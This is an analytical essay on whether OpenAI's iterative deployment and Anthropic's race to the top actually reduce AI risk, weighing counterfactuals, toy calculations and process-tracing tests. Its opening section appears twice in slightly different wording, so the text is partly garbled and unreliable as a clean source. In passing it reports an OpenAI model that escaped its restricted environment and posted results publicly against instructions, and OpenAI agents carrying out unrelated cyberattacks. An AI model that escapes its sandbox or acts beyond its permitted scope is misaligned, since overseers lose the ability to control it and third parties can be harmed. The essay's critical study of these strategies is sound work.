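# Iterative deployment and the race to the top: two causal claims by AI developers and the evidence for them

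## What OpenAI and Anthropic claim

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build the large AI models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, respectively. Both are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the highest capability available. Both describe what they build as dangerous. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, OpenAI wrote that it would operate as if the risks were existential, meaning large enough to threaten humanity's survival. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans.) A month later, in *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic conceded that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that the results could be catastrophic.

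A company in this position owes the public an explanation of why it builds powerful AI at all. Both companies point to the benefits, but the same benefits might come later, or from a more careful developer. A company can also argue that others will build powerful AI anyway. If so, staying out would change little, but it doesn't follow that taking part helps. To argue that it does, each company makes a causal claim. OpenAI claims that releasing successive models as it builds them, which it calls iterative deployment, gives society time to adapt. Anthropic claims that a safety-focused company at the frontier leads its competitors to adopt safer practices, which it calls a race to the top.

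Each claim involves a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the developer's action. Nobody can observe it, and the conclusion depends heavily on which counterfactual we choose. OpenAI's gradual releases look good almost by definition if the alternative is that it builds the same models in secret and then unveils a very strong one. The benefit is much less obvious if OpenAI would instead have released less and its rivals would have felt less pressure to hurry.

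The second comparison includes acceleration, which here means that one developer's actions cause the whole field to make faster AI progress or release systems earlier. Suppose a release gives the public a year's warning before a more dangerous capability arrives, but also spurs rivals to reach that capability eight months sooner. The public then has only four months' warning. Both companies recognized this problem early. OpenAI in 2023 listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the developments that could make it change its deployment plans. Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies.

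### OpenAI's claim: gradual release gives society time

OpenAI already made the basic claim in its 2023 essay. It argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one because people and institutions get time to understand what is happening, try the systems themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI wanted to avoid a situation with only one chance to get things right, where nobody could repair the damage if the first powerful system anyone encountered failed. Releasing weaker versions first would allow many smaller attempts while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI also noted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. If forecasts are that unreliable, releasing systems and quickly correcting them should work better than following a plan made in advance.

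By March 2025, OpenAI had stated three purposes for iterative deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment*: to improve the company's understanding of safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. OpenAI presents these as one package, but deployment can achieve one without the others.

- **Developer learning** happens inside the company. Staff watch how people use and abuse a model, then design the next round of safeguards. A fairly small release might be enough for much of this.
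- **Social adaptation** happens everywhere else, in schools, firms, security teams and governments. What the developer learns is beside the point here. Others have to respond, and they have to do it before a much stronger model arrives.
- **The spread of benefits** is a reason to release a model, but not a safety argument. It would apply just as well to a harmless product.

A popular chatbot could do very well on the third count while teaching its developer almost nothing about rare, catastrophic misuse.

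Developers also have to be able to correct the problems they learn about. As long as a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can restrict, patch or withdraw it. With open weights, a model's trained parameters are public, so anyone can download and run it, and no one can withdraw access afterwards. In 2023 OpenAI still listed open-sourcing models as one way it wanted to promote AI use. Two years later it wrote that decisions to share the weights of increasingly capable models should consider how a malicious party could modify them. It also foresaw cases in which it would limit a model to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself, so iterative deployment as OpenAI describes it does not mean giving everyone access to everything.

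OpenAI's chief executive restated the claim in *Our principles* in April 2026 (Altman, 2026). Under the heading of resilience, he wrote that society must contend with, understand and integrate "each successive level of AI capability". His examples are active defences: countermeasures that work against any pathogen, and the use of AI models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He added that OpenAI does not mean this as its only safety strategy, and that it may at times have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further.

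The 2023 text says that a gradual transition *gives* people time, while the 2026 text says that the co-evolution of society and technology *requires* time. The later wording seems to me more accurate, because releasing a model does not create time.

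## What OpenAI and Anthropic claim

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build the large AI models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Both are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Both also describe what they build as dangerous. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI wrote that it would operate as if the risks were existential, meaning large enough to threaten humanity's survival. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) A month later, in *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic acknowledged that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that the results could be catastrophic.

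A company in this position owes the public an explanation of why it builds powerful AI. Both companies point to the benefits, but the same benefits might come later or from a more careful developer. A company can also argue that others will build powerful AI anyway. If so, its abstention would change little, but it doesn't follow that its participation helps. Each company therefore makes a causal claim about how its participation helps. OpenAI claims that releasing successive models as it builds them, which it calls iterative deployment, gives society time to adapt. Anthropic claims that a safety-focused company at the frontier leads its competitors to adopt safer practices, which it calls a race to the top.

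Each claim compares what happened with what would have happened without the action in question. Nobody can observe the latter, and the conclusion depends heavily on which alternative is assumed. Gradual release looks good almost by definition if OpenAI would otherwise have built the same models in secret and then unveiled a very strong one, but its benefit is much less obvious if OpenAI would have released less and its rivals would have felt less pressure to hurry.

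That comparison involves acceleration, meaning faster AI progress or earlier releases across the field caused by one developer's actions. If a release would give the public a year's warning before a more dangerous capability arrives, but also spurs rivals to reach that capability eight months sooner, the public gets only four months' warning. Both companies recognized this problem early. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" in 2023 among the harms that could make it change its deployment plans, and Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies.

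### OpenAI: gradual release gives society time

OpenAI already made the basic claim in the 2023 essay. It argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one because people and institutions get time to understand what is happening, try the systems themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. It wanted to avoid having only one chance to get things right, where the first powerful system anyone encounters fails in a way nobody can repair. Releasing weaker versions first would mean taking many smaller risks instead, while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI also noted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. If forecasting works that badly, a tight loop of release and correction should do better than a plan made in advance.

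By March 2025, OpenAI had stated three explicit purposes for iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, these are to improve the company's understanding of safety and misuse, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. OpenAI presents them as one package, but a release can serve one without serving the others. For example, a popular chatbot could spread benefits very widely while teaching its developer almost nothing about rare, catastrophic misuse. Developers learn by watching how people use and abuse a model, then design the next safeguards, and a fairly small release might be enough for much of this. Social adaptation depends on schools, firms, security teams and governments responding before a much stronger model arrives. Spreading benefits is a reason to release a model but not a safety argument, and it would apply just as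 well to a harmless product.

The developer also has to be able to correct the problems it learns about. As long as a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can restrict it, patch it or take it down. With open weights, anyone can download a model's trained parameters and run them, so the developer cannot withdraw access afterwards. In 2023 OpenAI listed open-sourcing models among the ways it wanted to promote AI use. Two years later it wrote that decisions to share the weights of increasingly capable models should take account of how a malicious party could modify them. It also foresaw limiting some models to trusted users, or releasing tools that an AI had developed but not the AI itself, so iterative deployment as OpenAI describes it does not always mean releasing a model to everyone.

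OpenAI's chief executive restated the claim in April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), under the heading of resilience. He wrote that society must contend with "each successive level of AI capability", understand it and integrate it. His examples are active defences, such as countermeasures that work against any pathogen and the use of AI models to secure open-source software. He added that OpenAI does not intend this to be its only safety strategy, and may at times have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further.

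In the 2023 wording, a gradual transition *gives* people time, while in the 2026 wording, the co-evolution of society and technology *requires* time. The later wording is more careful, because releasing a model does not by itself slow anything down. It lets people start adapting earlier, but whether they finish depends on how soon the next level of capability arrives.

Altman was still defending the strategy in August 2026. *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a summary of an interview by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that he wants each generation of models to reach a very large public as soon as possible, so that OpenAI can observe alignment failures and security holes in real use. He also pointed out that the predicted catastrophes had not occurred and thought that forecasters should update on this. He recalled expecting GPT-4 to upend the software business in 2023, and attributed its failure to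 do so to the economy's inertia, which he welcomes because it makes the transition smoother. The same inertia may also weaken his argument, because firms that are slow to change their tools and habits may be just as slow to change their defences.

### Why the claim depends on continuous progress

Experience with one model is useful for the next only if the two are reasonably alike. In its 2025 text, OpenAI says it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that discontinuous world, a developer can learn little about the dangerous system from today's systems, and can only rehearse for it by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gives its hesitant release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 as an example. It now expects the first AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful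 systems. In this continuous world, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Without continuity, early release would still expose the public to risk, but developers would learn much less from it.

Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI during the GPT-2 release and later led its policy research, disputes some of this history. He denied that a belief in sudden progress had anything to do with the release, which in his view already was iterative deployment (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He worried more that the new account seemed to set up a burden of proof under which a developer keeps shipping unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI has also changed its published wording. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*,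 by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a version that calls the caution of the GPT-2 period "disproportionate" to the apparent power of the systems. The version now online calls the caution "outsized" and connects it with safety lessons. In 2026, Altman more bluntly described the GPT-2 worry as obviously misplaced in retrospect.

Continuous progress can still be fast. OpenAI's continuity premise bears on whether lessons carry over from one model to the next, but adaptation also needs enough time between models. In 2023 the company expected the final stages of the transition to go quickly, once AI could accelerate its own progress. *奥特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a July 2026 interview, reports that Altman described progress as a continuing exponential with no single tipping point. This restates the continuity premise, but on an exponential curve each step of a given size takes less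 time than the one before.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, and doubted that OpenAI's releases would fit that description. If the company's research runs far ahead of its products, users would encounter in one release what researchers had got used to over many months, even if progress in the laboratory was smooth.

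In 2023, Anthropic wrote that large models differ qualitatively from smaller ones, with sudden and unpredictable changes. It also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios, in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable, might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, Altman's point about catastrophes that did not occur is weak, because none would have occurred yet in either kind of scenario. The warning weakens the case for developer learning more than the case for social adaptation, since a government that had built an AI testing institute, for example, would keep it in either scenario. OpenAI partly accepts Anthropic's point and calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones.

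### Anthropic: a careful company changes its rivals

Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and they first publicly justified starting their own company mostly by the need for research access. *Core views* argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in near-human-level systems, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers who suspect such models of being dangerous need access to them to prove it. Buying access to another company's models would not be enough, because the research involves looking inside a model and retraining it. Anthropic acknowledged the acceleration of AI development as a drawback and gave the first version of Claude as an example of restraint. It trained the model in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

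Anthropic says little about other companies in this argument. In *Anthropic – Core Views on AI Safety*, a set of critical reading notes, Matuschak asked why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work, and why Anthropic's own incentives would not push it to accelerate. The first criticism is nearly right, though Anthropic did suggest in passing that alignment techniques that make models more valuable could give other developers a reason to invest in safety.

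Anthropic developed the idea of a race to the top in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Under the original version, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, stricter protections against misuse and theft had to be in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits Anthropic with publishing the first such policy, and in *Responsible Capability Scaling* the company wrote that it would like all frontier developers to adopt one. In 2024 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the commercial side of the argument in Time's *Inside Anthropic*, saying that the way the company competes in the market can spark a race to the top. By February 2026 Anthropic (2026) was describing that race as one of the hopes behind the original policy. The company had hoped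 that developers would have incentives to improve their safeguards instead of weakening them, and that the policies might become industry standards or inform laws.

The fullest statement came in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that by operating in this way Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI, compared with a world in which the company did not exist. He denied that the race to the top means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Instead, he described several routes by which one company's conduct reaches the rest:

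- Other developers can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.
- Responsible practices attract talented people, and rivals copy the practices in order to compete for them.
- Detailed public information about risks improves society's oversight of every developer.
- Customers and media exert a similar market-like pressure.

Not all of these routes require a company that competes with other developers. A university could publish a technique if it had access to a suitable model, and public information can work through governments even if no competitor wants to change. But rivals feel pressure over talent and customers only from a company that might take them. This is why Anthropic's claim depends on it being near the frontier, which also adds risk. Amodei accepts that the race to the top works better for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the field. His comparison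 with a world without Anthropic therefore holds only if the safety gained through all these routes outweighs the risk Anthropic adds through its own models and through acceleration. Evidence that rivals copied Anthropic is not enough to show this.

The race-to-the-top claim is also narrower than a promise that competition will make AI safe. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mainly objects that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely, and that a single developer that ignores the example may be enough to cause a disaster. Anthropic uses similar reasoning to explain why it will not simply stop. In its 2026 policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company warned that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would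 set the pace". But if careless developers can set the pace whenever a careful one stops, the careful one's example has limited influence on them.

Both companies have a commercial interest in their accounts, which is a further reason for caution. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The companies' theories may still be true, but this interest makes the companies' confidence in them weak evidence.

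### Where the two arguments overlap

Each company also uses parts of the other's argument. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, had helped inspire the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 AI companies signed at an international summit. This is a race-to-the-top claim, though OpenAI doesn't call it that. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman went further and wrote that iterative deployment, controversial at first, had become the industry standard. Anthropic counts the spread of safety frameworks as a success of its Responsible Scaling Policy and names OpenAI among the companies the policy influenced. The two accounts are compatible, but both companies claim some credit for the spread of safety frameworks.

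Anthropic has meanwhile taken up the argument about time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that the November one follows up, proposed slowing the improvement of AI capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up and the public could deliberate about how to use the technology. In OpenAI's argument, society adapts to each model as it comes out. Amodei wants developers to adjust their speed as well, because he judged that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer.

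In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that intense competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for setting a common pace.

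## What each claim predicts and what would count against it

Each company's claim is true only if several smaller claims are all true, and any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a release can reveal a problem that nobody then fixes, or a rival can adopt the same safety policy as Anthropic for reasons that have nothing to do with Anthropic. It therefore helps to list the smaller claims and decide what would count against each one before looking at the evidence.

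For iterative deployment, the chain is:

1. Release reveals problems that would otherwise have stayed hidden for longer.
2. People respond in a way that reduces the harm.
3. The response arrives before the next level of capability does, or before misuse spreads.
4. Release does not itself shorten the time available.

The word "otherwise" matters in the first link because the alternative to public release is seldom total secrecy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured, such as breaking out of its restricted environment. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that use reveals problems that testing misses, but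 it gives little reason to think the users must include the public. Mowshowitz distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment for a similar reason. He thinks a developer can be far more aggressive with closed deployment because the developer has better options if something goes wrong.

The second link has a counterfactual problem too. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) notes that society typically adapts to new technologies over time, so people would probably respond to AI even if developers released it less gradually. Gradual release deserves credit only for making that response faster or more effective.

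For the race to the top, the chain is:

1. The leading company bears a real cost for a safer practice.
2. Its competitors learn of the practice.
3. They adopt it because of the leader.
4. They apply it in substance and not only on paper.
5. The gain in safety exceeds the harm from acceleration.

For the race to the top to work, a practice's cost has to fall within a fairly narrow range. If the practice pays for itself, competitors will probably adopt it once they hear of it, whoever goes first. If it is ruinous, they won't follow anyone. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead. Dubach writes in *Two Anthropics* that the company's annualized revenue still rose from zero to roughly $10 billion within three years. Rivals could conclude from this that careful practices are affordable, as the race to the top requires. But the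 same growth is also consistent with those practices having cost Anthropic very little.

The third link is usually the hardest to establish. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published its own. *Don't rely on a race to the top* cites this delay as a sign that the race is slow. The delay also makes the cause harder to identify, because Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in the meantime and so had at least two possible reasons to publish.

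### When adaptation comes in time

Let A be the adaptation time, counted from a capability's first appearance until the people who have to respond have done enough to prevent serious harm. Let B be the adaptation buffer, the time from that first appearance until the capability is widely available, including to those who would misuse it. Adaptation comes in time only if

A < B.

The term "adaptation buffer" comes from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member. She argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that once somebody has reached a given level of AI capability, the cost of reaching it again falls dramatically. A capability that first required a world-class computing cluster may run on a good laptop a couple of years later, so nobody can keep it from bad actors indefinitely. The buffer is the time before the capability spreads, and it is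 still valuable because defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner would extend the buffer at both ends. Developers can make it end later by delaying open releases, and better forecasts let people start preparing earlier, possibly before the capability exists. For example, she thought the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of doing so.

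A is the delay before anyone outside the developer knows that defensive work is needed, plus the time that work takes. Release shortens the delay, but it also shortens B if it prompts rivals to work faster or helps them reproduce the model.

Take some invented figures. A developer keeps a new capability secret for 10 months, defenders then need 12 months, and the capability becomes widely available after 20. A is 22 months, so the defenders finish two months late. If the developer instead releases the model after two months, A falls to 14. What happens next depends on how much the release speeds up everyone else:

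- If it brings wide availability forward by less than six months, the defenders finish in time.
- If it brings it forward by between six and eight months, they finish late, but less late than under secrecy.
- If it brings it forward by more than eight months, they would have been better off with secrecy.

A public release with weak safeguards is an especially difficult case, because defenders can find themselves starting work on the same day the buffer ends. The argument for release then has to rest on the warning defenders got from earlier, weaker models. This is another reason iterative deployment depends on continuous progress.

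A also has no single value. Installing a software update may take minutes, while Toner's examples of adaptation include reworking the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic. If an attacker needs only one poorly protected hospital, A lasts until the slowest hospitals have caught up, so the average defender may be the wrong one to measure. Adaptation that requires new laws may take years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions with Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello, while he writes that AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

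Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. She doubts that people could cope if AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and geopolitical turmoil. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. She restricts her argument to misuse and is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control. OpenAI's claim is broader, since it covers society's adjustment to AI as a whole. Evidence that software companies fixed their products in time would therefore support only part of it.

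### When a good example outweighs acceleration

The last link of the race to the top can also be written as an inequality. The leader's example reduces total risk only if

rivals' share of total risk × added probability of adoption × risk cut by the practice > risk added by acceleration.

The added probability is the chance that rivals adopt the practice given the leader's example, minus the chance that they would have adopted it anyway. The risk cut is the fraction of the risk from rivals' models that the practice removes as they actually apply it. The risk added by acceleration is expressed as a fraction of total risk.

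This calculation uses invented numbers. Rivals account for 80% of total risk, the leader's example raises the probability that they adopt a practice from 40% to 70%, and the practice cuts an adopter's risk by a fifth. The leader's example therefore removes 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.048, or 4.8%, of total risk. If the leader also accelerates the field enough to add more than 4.8%, its net effect is harmful, even though its example worked as intended.

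Fairly small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot. If government pressure would have raised the probability of adoption to 65% without the leader, the leader adds only five percentage points and the benefit falls to 0.8%. If, in addition, rivals apply the practice half as effectively, the benefit falls to 0.4%.

The benefit also depends on which rivals adopt the practice. Suppose the careful ones account for 20% of total risk and become 60 points more likely to adopt it, while the careless ones account for 60% and ignore it. The simple average across the two groups is still 30 points, but the benefit is now 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 2.4%. A leader that mainly persuades companies already inclined to be careful could gain many followers but reduce the risk only slightly.

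A leader can spread several practices, which counts in Anthropic's favour because their benefits roughly add up, while the harm from acceleration counts only once. However, the inequality leaves out the risk from the leader's own models. This is reasonable if the question is only whether the leader's example helps, but Amodei compares the actual world with one in which Anthropic doesn't exist. In the invented example, the leader accounts for the remaining 20% of total risk. Without it, other developers would have served most of its customers and hired most of its staff, and would have created much of the same risk. If they had created nine tenths of it, the leader's existence would still add the other 2% of total risk, in addition to the harm from acceleration.

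I don't know of credible estimates for any of these quantities.

### Hoop tests and smoking-gun tests

AI development has only one history, with no control group. Political scientists have the same difficulty when they explain a single event, such as a government's decision not to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. One of their methods is process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. Two of the tests it describes are useful here.

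A hypothesis must pass a **hoop test** to remain under consideration, but passing does not confirm it. Passing a **smoking-gun test** strongly supports a hypothesis, while failing weakens it only somewhat. Collier illustrates both with a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer. One suspect passes a hoop test because he owned a possible murder weapon, but many innocent people own such things. The smoking-gun evidence is that somebody drugged a stable boy with opium hidden in a curry. This ties the trainer's household to the crime, because only a member of the household could have arranged the curry.

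The order of events is an obvious hoop test for the race to the top. If a rival settled on a practice before it could have known about Anthropic's, Anthropic's example was not the cause. A smoking gun would be a memo, written at the time, in which the rival's managers decide to adopt the practice because they are losing recruits to Anthropic. Hardly anybody would write this memo if that weren't the real reason, but many managers might act for this reason without writing it down.

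This illustration of how the two tests differ also uses invented numbers. It starts with a 50% probability that Anthropic's example caused a rival to adopt a practice.

- **Hoop test:** The right order of events turns up in 98% of cases where the claim is true and 60% of cases where it is false. Finding it raises the probability of the claim from 50% to only 62%. Finding the wrong order lowers it to about 5%.
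- **Smoking-gun test:** The memo turns up in 20% of true cases and 2% of false ones. Finding it raises the probability to 91%. Failing to find it lowers the probability only to 45%.

Much of the evidence people offer for both companies' claims is that events happened in the order the claims predict. For example, Anthropic published a safety framework and others followed, or OpenAI released a model and schools later changed their rules. Such sequences are weak evidence for the claims, although the claims would be much harder to defend if these events had not happened.

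In 2026, clear evidence of copying emerged from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI's long-running model found an improved training method. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, but it got around its restrictions and submitted them to the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7, cite the submission, so there is little doubt about who influenced whom. Influence on safety policies is rarely this easy to trace, because companies don't have to say where they got an idea or why they adopted it.

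The strength of a test depends on background assumptions. Similar wording in two companies' policies looks like a smoking gun if the wording is unusual, but not if both companies could have taken it from the same government document. Mahoney, another political scientist, points out that when such assumptions are in considerable doubt, a hoop or smoking-gun test gives only weak evidence for or against the hypothesis. Several weak pieces of evidence can still add up if they come from different sources.

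Rival explanations can also both be true. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepts that his article had treated them too simply as mutually exclusive. For instance, a government might model its approach on Anthropic's policy and press other developers to adopt something similar. Both Anthropic and the government would then have contributed, and the relevant question would be whether the government would have asked for the same thing without Anthropic's example.

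Evidence is often more informative when two explanations predict different patterns. If competition for talent and customers spreads a practice, the companies that compete most directly with Anthropic should adopt it first and advertise it to job candidates. If legal pressure spreads it, adoption should follow deadlines and jurisdictions, even among companies that don't compete with Anthropic for talent or customers. Similarly, if iterative deployment helps defenders prepare, those with early access to a model should fix the relevant weaknesses sooner than equally competent defenders without it.

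### Predictions and disconfirming results

The table sets out what each link predicts, what else could produce the same observation, and which results would count against the link.

| Link | What we should see if it holds | Rival explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Iterative deployment** | | | |
| Release reveals problems | Users and outside researchers find important failures that the developer had missed | Better tests or a smaller trial would have found the same failures | Wide release adds almost nothing to what limited trials had already found |
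| People respond | Developers, firms or governments make changes aimed at the problem that the release revealed | They had already planned the changes, or were responding to another developer's model | Well-known problems persist through several generations of models |
| The response arrives in time | Defences are in place before the capability spreads, and attacks that would once have worked now fail | Few attackers tried, so the defences faced no real test | Serious misuse spreads although weaker models had given plenty of warning |
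| Release does not shorten the time | Rivals keep to their earlier schedules and budgets after a major release | Rivals were already working as fast as they could | Rivals bring launches forward and name the release as the reason |
| **Race to the top** | | | |
| The leader bears a real cost | Anthropic loses sales or time by following a practice that its rivals don't follow | The product wasn't ready, or the caution was good marketing | Anthropic drops the practice when it becomes expensive |
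| Competitors learn of the practice | Rivals' staff study or discuss Anthropic's version before they adopt their own | Both companies took the idea from academic researchers | Rivals had already decided on the practice before they could have known of Anthropic's |
| They adopt it because of the leader | Close competitors adopt it first, and their records mention Anthropic or the recruits they lost to it | A law, a summit or a scandal pushed every company at once | Companies that don't compete with Anthropic adopt it just as quickly |
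| They apply it in substance | Rivals delay or restrict a model that they would otherwise have released | The delay had a commercial or technical cause | Rivals weaken or waive the practice when it threatens a launch |
| The gain exceeds the harm from acceleration | The practice changes important decisions at rivals, while Anthropic's releases have little effect on their speed | The models were less dangerous than people feared, so the risk was low anyway | Rivals speed up because of Anthropic, and the practices they copied change few decisions |

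Evidence for the early links is easiest to find, because developers publish accounts of failures and policies. That evidence can make a whole chain look stronger than it is. If each of the five links in the race to the top had an 80% chance of holding, given that the previous ones did, the whole chain would have a 33% chance of holding.

A link that fails in one area also doesn't always defeat the claim in others. If schools adapted too slowly to chatbots, software companies might still have adapted in time to AI hacking tools. Rivals might copy Anthropic's work on model behaviour but ignore its security policies. The two companies therefore cannot treat success in one area as evidence that their claims hold in the areas where failure would be worst.

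### What the developers say would change their minds

OpenAI has said several times that it might change course. Its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* named the harms that could make it change its deployment plans, but not how much harm would be enough. It also called it important that safety progress increase relative to capability progress. This could have become a useful test, but OpenAI didn't say how to measure either kind of progress.

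The later statements are similar. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was open to being wrong about how AI progress would unfold, and that a model's risks might one day be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. In 2026, Altman promised transparency about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, and said he could imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to give users less freedom for the sake of resilience. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* comes closer to setting a limit. It says that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. But this limit applies to a future kind of system, and OpenAI would still have to decide when it had built one and what counts as control.

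Without an agreed threshold, a company that promises to be careful later can always say that the time has not yet come. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the 2023 essay with an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Miles Brundage's objection about the burden of proof is closely related.

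OpenAI has also treated different outcomes as support for its strategy. After its long-running model broke out of its restrictions, the company concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Altman has cited the absence of the predicted catastrophes as evidence for the strategy, and he says even the misplaced worry about GPT-2 led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. These readings are compatible, since a strategy that works should produce many small failures and few large ones. But weak models would produce the same pattern for a while even if the strategy did not work.

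A better test would be whether learning from the small failures prevents larger ones of the same kind. OpenAI reported that its new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions when it replayed earlier tasks, and that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. A similar but worse failure after such repairs would count against developer learning, as would a severe failure with no milder precursor. Mowshowitz also requires that a developer use iterative deployment partly to figure out when to stop, so a company that learned a great deal from each release but would never stop because of it would fail his test.

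Anthropic was more specific in 2023 about what would change its role. It wrote that if its efforts to develop better safety techniques failed, that would be a key indicator of its pessimistic scenario, in which AI safety is unsolvable. It would then gather evidence, sound the alarm and try to direct the world's efforts towards preventing dangerous AI. Anthropic also said it would act as though it might be in this scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

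Amodei repeated part of this in November 2026, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. The original Responsible Scaling Policy contained a related commitment, which Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, summarized as a pledge to stop building AI tools whose capabilities exceeded Anthropic's ability to control them. Anthropic loosened that pledge in 2026 to compete with other AI companies, according to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*.

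These conditions all concern whether AI can be made safe, not whether Anthropic makes other developers safer. Safe AI could be possible while rivals ignore Anthropic's example and speed up because of its products. The race to the top would then have failed, but none of the stated conditions would require Anthropic to stop.

Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI development in response to evidence. In September 2026, he explained that slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them with the extra time. Two developments persuaded him otherwise. AI had begun to advance drastically faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task. He didn't ask how much Anthropic had contributed to the faster progress, although this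 would bear directly on whether its participation had helped overall.

In November he wrote that "our track record validates the overall strategy", while acknowledging many mistakes. The evidence he gives alongside this claim is that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead. This supports only the first link, that the leader makes a real sacrifice. He names no result that would have shown the strategy to be wrong. He also says the effects on rivals are often implicit and decentralized, so people underestimate them. This may be true, but it makes a lack of visible influence too easy to explain away.

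His account of recruitment is much easier to test. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he writes, once a few candidates have done so, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. Anthropic could list these practices and the dates on which candidates mentioned them, and independent researchers could ask the other companies what they did next. The list would have to include practices that nobody copied. If rivals were no more likely to adopt the listed practices than comparable ones that no candidate had mentioned, Amodei would be wrong about the mechanism he describes in most detail.

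## What developers learn from releasing a model

OpenAI has let outsiders use its language models since June 2020, so there is a fairly long record of what a developer learns this way. The first link between iterative deployment and improved safety holds only if use reveals failures that testing misses and the developer then fixes them. The evidence is stronger that use reveals such failures than that the developer fixes them.

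### What GPT-3 taught OpenAI

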